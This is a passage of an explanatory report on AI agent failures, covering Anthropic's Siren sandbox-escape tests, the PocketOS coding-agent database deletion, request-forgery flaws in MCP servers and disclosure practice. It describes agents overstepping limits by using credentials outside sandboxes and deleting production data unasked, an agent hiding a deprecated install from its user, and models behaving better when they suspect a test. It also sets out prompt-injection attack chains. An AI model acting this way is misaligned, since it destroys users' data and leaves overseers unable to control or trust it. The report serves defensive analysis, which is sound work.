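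Two more cases involved resources, one in which agents wasted them in a loop and one that resulted in a denial of service. Under OpenClaw's default settings, costs can grow even when nobody is using an agent. The software calls the model every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention, which comes to 48 calls a day for each agent, or 288 for all six. Each call includes the agent's instructions and profile files in the context. In the study, these scheduled checks often failed to run, so the actual number of calls was presumably lower.

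The cases about authority are the most relevant to an agent that serves a team. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and another case describes how someone could impersonate an owner. A display name on Discord doesn't prove who is typing, but it may be the only evidence the model has. As with the labels on shared memory, the host should establish identity in software rather than leave it to the model.

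The agents also resisted some attacks. The paper describes five further cases, including a refusal to help forge emails and a rejected attempt at social engineering. These cases make the account more balanced, but they don't establish a failure rate, because the researchers chose representative cases and didn't count comparable attempts. The study is still good evidence that these failures can happen with real accounts and ordinary conversation, which the larger benchmarks can't show.

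### Credentials outside the sandbox

An agent may also misuse a credential to finish its work. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before deployment. The agent gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish.

*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) describes Siren, a honeypot test with 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait is a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never tell the agent to leave the sandbox or allow it to use what is outside. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards that protect its products.

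*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the headline result from Anthropic's November release, that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 behaved much better than Mythos 5 while also being more capable.

Anthropic's choice of measure makes a big difference to how these models look. Siren distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. 杨 gives these results for the first and third:

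| Model | Reached outside or tried to | Used something outside without reasonable authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | | 12.7% |
| Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 | 21–32% | 0.6–1.6% |

The 3.1% appears to be the second measure, since it falls between the two ranges in the bottom row. The first measure may matter more for protecting secrets, because if an agent opens a file of passwords and then decides not to use them, the passwords are already in its context.

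Anthropic hasn't fully established why the newer models do better, though its researchers think training on respecting boundaries may have helped. When the system prompt described the sandbox and its limits, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68 to 96%. For the newest models, they fell to about 2% or less. Adding a tool for reporting flaws and an automatic check on each action reduced unauthorised use to zero for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5.

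Instructions worked much better here than they did against prompt injection, probably because no attacker was trying to override them. A malicious ticket claiming that the rules had changed might undo some of the gain. Anthropic warns that these measures don't replace a properly configured sandbox, and that the percentages don't estimate risk in ordinary use. Every scenario deliberately tempts the model, and most real tasks don't. But the behaviour also occurs outside Siren. In its September system card, Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, which the company rated as a low-severity incident.

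### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real work, which would make the measured rate too low. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could therefore reflect better detection of tests. The size of the effect is hard to determine because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

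Realistic details help, such as ordinary file names and a workspace with some history. Comparing test results with records of everyday use also helps, although those records probably contain few of the rare situations that a test is meant to create.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and take a real system for a simulation. This can be more dangerous, because the model may then do things it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet, and it broke into real systems. A test therefore needs a boundary that holds whatever the model believes about its surroundings. For this reason, Anthropic ran Siren's flawed sandboxes inside a second, hardened one, so that an agent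 that escaped the first still could not reach anything real.

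## Failure reports and what they changed

Failure reports cover flaws and accidents in systems that people use, including combinations of mistakes that researchers did not think of when choosing hazards for a stress test.

### Kinds of report

Readers learn most from a report that gives the sequence of events, the permission the agent or attacker used, the missing barrier, the extent of the damage, and the fix. Few reports give all five, partly because different people write them for different purposes.

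| Kind | Who writes it | What it usually gives | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability advisory | The software's maintainers or a public database | Affected versions, severity, the missing check and the fix | Whether anyone suffered harm |
| Company post-mortem | A company involved in the failure | Sequence of events and fix | Facts that embarrass the company |
| Researcher's disclosure | The person who found the flaw | How the flaw works and how the maintainers responded | How common the flaw is elsewhere |
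| Incident database entry | Editors or software, working from press reports | A short summary that readers can compare with other cases | Technical detail |

IBM's advisory *Unauthenticated Cross-User MCP Resource Access and Tool Execution* (2026) describes a flaw in Langflow, an open-source program for building agents. People without an account could read other users' files and run tools with the highest privileges, because one type of MCP connection didn't properly check who owned a project. The advisory gives the affected versions, a severity score of 9.1 out of 10 and the version with the fix. It describes a possible attack rather than an actual one, so it has no sequence of events.

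Evidence of real attacks is harder to find. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. According to Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026), the first MCP flaw entered the catalogue on 2 September 2026. It was in the LiteLLM gateway, which let a request through when its identity check failed.

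### How an agent deleted a production database

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the one its customers relied on. The company's founder gives the customer's side (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and an employee of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, gives the provider's (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Together they establish this sequence:

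1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which developers use for testing. It ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. Nobody had asked for this.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It sent a deletion request directly to Railway's API. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, but the volume held production data.

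The deletion took nine seconds. The two accounts describe the rest differently:

| | Crane (customer) | Abdelwahab (provider) |
|---|---|---|
| Permission used | A token created for managing web domains, with no warning that it could do more | A token for the whole account, the broadest type available |
| Missing barrier | No confirmation, and no limit on what the token could do | No delay on deletions through the API, although the dashboard had one of 48 hours |
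| Reach | The database and its backups, leaving a three-month-old copy | The database, which Railway later recovered in full |
| Fix | Asks for confirmations, narrower tokens and separate backups | Adds the 48-hour delay to the API and to the deletion of backups |

Crane claims that every Railway token has full access. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including one for a single project and environment, but admits that the choice wasn't obvious during token creation. A token limited to staging should have prevented the deletion. But the ordinary types on that list restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows, so a token for managing a live service's domains could presumably still delete that service's data.

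The accounts differ on how far the damage went because Crane wrote before Railway had recovered the data. Someone who read only Crane's account would think that three months of data had been lost permanently. On the Saturday, people were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab's account includes almost none of this.

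Incident databases can preserve an incomplete account of a failure. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry dated three days after the deletion, reports significant data loss. AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, which draws on three reports, mentions that Railway helped recover the data.

Crane also relies heavily on what the agent wrote when asked to explain itself. It said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it said it had broken. This is weaker evidence than a log of its requests, because a model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with what caused its earlier action. The main rule it quoted covered destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, so it didn't clearly forbid a request to Railway.

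The 48-hour delay is a good fix because it doesn't depend on predicting what an agent will do, and it also protects people from their own mistakes. It would not help with a leaked secret or a large bill, because restoring a file undoes neither. Crane had also asked for tokens limited to specific operations and for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete alone. Abdelwahab announces neither and promises only to reconsider how Railway presents the choice of tokens.

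Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's own MCP server, which issues short-lived access tokens and lets users choose which projects an agent can reach. Both features would have helped here. But an agent can still misuse a tool it has permission to use, as Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration showed, so the claim that the server's fixed list of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

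### The same flaw in unrelated servers

In October 2026, the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin disclosed that five organisations had fixed the same type of flaw in their MCP servers. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists them as Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

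The flaw is called server-side request forgery. It lets an outsider choose where a server sends its requests. Suppose our ticket server has a tool that fetches web pages which customers mention in their tickets:

1. A malicious ticket persuades the agent to fetch an address that leads to a machine inside the company's network.
2. The model writes the address into an ordinary tool call.
3. The ticket server sends the request. The internal machine may accept it because it comes from inside the network.
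4. The server returns the reply as a tool result, and it enters the model's context.

The customer could not have reached that machine directly, so the ticket server has become a confused deputy. The reply may also contain a secret, because programs on cloud servers can often get credentials from an internal address.

According to NIST's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases cleaned up the values users supplied, but didn't check the address it was about to contact or restrict redirects, which send a visitor from one site to another. The flaw affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and has a severity score of 8.0 out of 10. Google's fix lets operators specify allowed and blocked ranges of addresses.

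JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents, but only one checked the site against a list of permitted domains. The other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan introduced this flaw when it adapted the server from an Amazon project, which never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. Weaviate fixed a similar flaw by restricting one of its modules to Google's servers.

Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural, and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. Five unrelated cases support the prediction, but they don't show how common the flaw is, because we don't know how many servers Mohiuddin examined without finding it. Request forgery is an old problem in web software, but with agents, a model picks the address, and a stranger's text can influence the model.

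Other reports suggest that even security-conscious developers can easily get it wrong. GitLab's *CVE-2026-58196* (2026) describes the flaw in ToolHive, which treats all MCP servers as untrusted and runs each one in a container. The faulty code ran outside the container. On 2 December, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) listed another case, with a severity score of 9.2, in which the flaw was in the server's functions for checking addresses.

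A server's address check can fail because a domain name may point to a harmless machine during the check and to an internal one when the server connects. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft standard by the same researcher, therefore proposes checking the address at the moment of connection and again after every redirect. The draft also recommends that the operating system or container restrict the server's outgoing traffic, which still helps if the server's own check has a bug.

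### Why a fix may not protect users

A team may never receive a fix if its coding agent installs an abandoned server. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which Glow Labs, part of a security company, studied transcripts of real coding sessions. When a developer asked for a GitHub server, for example, the agent chose an old, abandoned reference server, although GitHub maintains its own.

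In 98% of the sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server, the agent appears to have taken the name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the server by name. The study covered only these sessions, so the 98% doesn't measure how often agents install or suggest deprecated servers. The pattern appeared with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

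Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in these servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent operate a web browser. A prompt injection can make that server run any command on the developer's machine, even if the developer approved only web browsing. The maintainers closed the report as out of scope because they had stopped supporting the servers in May 2025. They offered to consider adding a deprecation warning to the package.

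Warning an agent may not help much. In one session, the agent looked up a package, learned that it was deprecated and installed it anyway without telling the user. Ordinary security scanners also miss the problem, because the flaws have no CVE identifiers and the servers don't appear in a project's dependency list.

The deprecated packages have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025, so people still seem to rely on these servers. The number of users may be much lower, because an automated system may download the same package many times a day. Glow Labs has seen no attacks. Makers of agent software could block the installation of these servers, but each would have to do so separately. Without waiting for them, a team can keep its own list of approved servers and block the rest.

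Langflow had a different problem, as users who installed a fix were still exposed. IBM's August 2026 bulletin, *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization*, describes a flaw that gave people without an account the system's highest privileges, because a check left out the default authentication setting. IBM calls this "an incomplete fix of a prior remediation" but doesn't name the earlier fix. The June repair is a plausible candidate because it concerned the same type of connection.

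Another failure, in October, involved automatic login. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) reports that Langflow gave an administrator's session to anyone who contacted its login address, and that this feature was on by default. Earlier fixes had shortened how long its access tokens lasted, but a stranger could still request one. In July, IBM (2026) had also reported incomplete checks on MCP configuration files.

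| Bulletin | Flaw | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June | Missing ownership check on MCP projects | 1.0.0 to 1.9.6 |
| 2 July | Incomplete checks on MCP configuration files | 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 |
| 21 August | Missing authentication on MCP projects | 1.0.0 to 1.11.1 |
| 28 October | Automatic login open to strangers | 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 |

A team that installed version 1.10.0 to fix the June flaw was running software with the July flaw, and the same thing happened with the next two updates. Each update was worth installing because it fixed a serious flaw, but a team that relied on updates alone would have been exposed all summer. Keeping Langflow off the public internet would have protected the team from most outsiders during that time.

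Users may still need to act after the code is completely fixed. The flaw in MCP's official Python SDK, which The Hacker News reported in September, left unattended clients vulnerable until developers also changed a setting. Similarly, a leaked secret that survives in forks works until its owner revokes it.

In several of these cases, the missing safeguard already existed on another route to the same action. Railway delayed deletions in its dashboard but not in its API, and JPMorgan checked addresses in one tool but not in a related tool. Langflow's August bulletin describes old endpoints that still worked but lacked the ownership check that their newer equivalents had. A team that receives a report should therefore fix the reported route and look for every other route to the same action.

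### How reports become guidance

Public bodies and industry groups condense individual advisories into general advice because few teams have time to read them all. The NSA (2026) said when it released its guidance on 20 May 2026 that patching individual interfaces would not be enough to fix MCP's risks. The guidance itself cites the GitHub and WhatsApp demonstrations, research on tools that ran injected commands, and a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers.

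Many of the NSA's recommendations clearly relate to these cases, though it doesn't match them one by one. It advises teams to keep tools for public data apart from tools for sensitive data, which would have interrupted the GitHub attack. It also advises using supported servers. The NSA had noticed that many popular servers no longer had maintainers six months before Glow Labs published its findings. It also recommends filtering outgoing traffic, logging each tool call with its parameters and the identities involved, and scanning the network for unapproved servers.

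Several of the cases listed under the heading of real-world security issues are demonstrations by researchers. They show that the attacks work, but not that criminals use them often.

The paper also predates the July revision of MCP, and its references are to the November 2025 rules. Most of its criticisms still apply, at least in part:

| Criticism in May | Position after July |
|---|---|
| Authorisation is optional | Still applies |
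| MCP doesn't link a session to a user's identity | MCP's own sessions are gone, but a server that accepts a state handle without checking the user has the same weakness |
| MCP leaves the renewal and revocation of access tokens largely to developers | Appears to apply still, since July's main changes concerned issuers and client registration |
| MCP can't enforce human approval | Still applies |
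| Developers decide what to log | Standard tracing fields make records easier to link, but operators still have to keep the records |
| Developers deploy servers with unsafe settings | Still applies, and a new specification can't fix it alone |

Guidance can go out of date quickly. Syed's June draft would forbid servers from processing a tool call before the opening exchange is complete, but MCP removed that exchange in July. Syed also claims that MCP has no binding security requirements, although its authorisation rules contain several, such as the audience check. The draft is one person's proposal, not an internet standard, and was due to expire on 3 December.

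OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common security flaws in web applications, is preparing a similar list for MCP. The list was still a beta version in late November 2026, and OWASP was collecting feedback before a final release. Its ten entries are:

1. Exposed secrets and badly managed access tokens
2. Permissions that grow over time
3. Tool poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a tool or its output
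4. Compromised software dependencies
5. Command injection
6. Prompt injection
7. Weak authentication and authorisation
8. Missing logs
9. Servers that nobody approved
10. Context shared too widely between tasks, users or agents

The PocketOS deletion fits the first two entries in OWASP's list well, even though the agent called Railway's API without using MCP. Langflow's flaws belong under the seventh. Request forgery has no entry of its own, but the fifth loosely covers it because OWASP includes API calls built from unchecked input. Deprecated servers don't fit neatly under the fourth entry, because nobody has tampered with them, or under the ninth, because a team may have approved them years ago.

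No entry in the OWASP list covers runaway costs, so a team that used it as its only checklist could pass every item without setting a spending limit. The NSA warns about recursive requests and overloaded servers, but more as a threat to availability than to budgets.

### Which changes came from a report

An improvement that follows a report may have other causes. The NSA published its paper in May and MCP dropped its sessions in July, but the maintainers had already announced the release candidate in May, and the proposal to remove sessions gave its own reasons, such as unreliable behaviour across clients. The paper may have affected how companies use MCP, but there is no good evidence that it changed the protocol.

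The link between a report and a change is much clearer when the organisation names the report as its reason. Google's advisory credits Mohiuddin. Abdelwahab presents Railway's 48-hour delay as a response to the PocketOS deletion, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes the post as a partial admission of fault. For the other four organisations in the October disclosure, most of what Stanciuc reports comes from Mohiuddin. It may well be accurate, but it is Mohiuddin's own account of having influenced them.

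Company posts can also mix new protections with old ones. Abdelwahab describes the new delay alongside staged changes, restricted environments and the MCP server, but Railway already had the last three. It was promoting the MCP server the day before the deletion.

Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* describes two changes to the company's database management software. The software used to offer to erase a database when its structure no longer matched the developer's files. Version 6.5 removed that offer, and the post links the change to a specific issue report. Version 6.15 refuses the most destructive commands from agents it detects until a person consents. The post links this change only to release notes, so it doesn't show whether a particular accident was the cause.

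### Under-reporting and disclosure

Many failures probably never become public. The NSA found that many MCP implementations keep minimal logs or none, so some teams can't tell that anything went wrong. Others know but have little reason to announce it. Asana told its customers about its data exposure 12 days after discovering it, but a company whose agent deletes an internal database may have no affected customers to notify. We know about the PocketOS failure largely because Crane complained publicly within minutes.

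This makes it risky to compare products by their number of published flaws. IBM publishes detailed bulletins about Langflow, including one on a cache that could give a user another person's tool connection if both had chosen the same server name (IBM's *Langflow is vulnerable to information disclosure*). A competitor with no bulletins may have safer software, or may not have looked for flaws. The counts also depend on where researchers look. Akamai examined three popular database servers and found familiar flaws in all of them, including one with the maximum severity score of 10.

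People who publish failure reports often have something to gain. Crane had contacted lawyers and was angry with two suppliers. Railway's post advertises its agent products, Glow Labs belongs to a security company, and Syed's draft describes the author's own scanner. Their reports may still be true, but the firmest facts are those that the opposing sides agree on, such as the immediate deletion and the storage of a token with broad permissions in a file.

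Publishing a flaw can also help attackers, who can learn from the advisory which versions to look for and roughly what is wrong before many users have updated. But keeping quiet after a fix offers limited protection when software is open source, because attackers can compare the old code with the new. It also leaves users with no reason to update quickly.

Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise. The researcher privately tells the maintainers, who prepare a fix, and both sides publish the details once users can install it. Lutra Security's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) shows that Google reserved an identifier for the flaw on 3 July and published the details four weeks later, on 31 July. Syed cites other reports of request forgery that people filed directly in public issue trackers, where attackers could read them as soon as the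 maintainers could.

The compromise works less well if nobody will write a fix. The deprecated servers will never be patched, so Glow Labs was right to warn people, who can at least uninstall them. The decision is harder for the five US federal servers that, according to Mohiuddin, still have open findings. One of them handles claims for military veterans. Announcing the open findings puts pressure on the agency, but it also gives attackers a target, and veterans can't move their claims to a safer server in the meantime.
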